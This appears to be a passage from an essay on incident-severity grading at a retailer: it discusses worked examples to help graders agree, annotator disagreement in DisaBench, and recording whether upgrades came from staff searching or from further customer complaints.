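Worked examples beside each level could help graders agree. In *DisaBench*, the four annotators ranked categories of harm in almost the same order, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Such graders differ on where each level starts, which examples can show. The most useful examples are borderline, such as a fault that has harmed 95 customers and is still running. However, someone has to write the examples and revise them whenever a threshold changes, and staff may match an incident to the example it resembles without counting the customers harmed. Ranganathan and colleagues refined their rulebook after a trial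 but published agreement only for the final version, so their study doesn't show how much the changes helped.

Finally, the retailer should record what caused each upgrade. Suppose it upgraded 20 incidents to High or Critical last year, 8 because staff searched for other victims and 12 only after more customers complained. In those 12 cases, customers did work that the retailer should have done, so it can aim to lower the share of upgrades that follow further complaints. It shouldn't penalise teams for upgrades, or they will stop making them. It also needs to track the number of complaints, because the share would also fall if the retailer made complaining harder.
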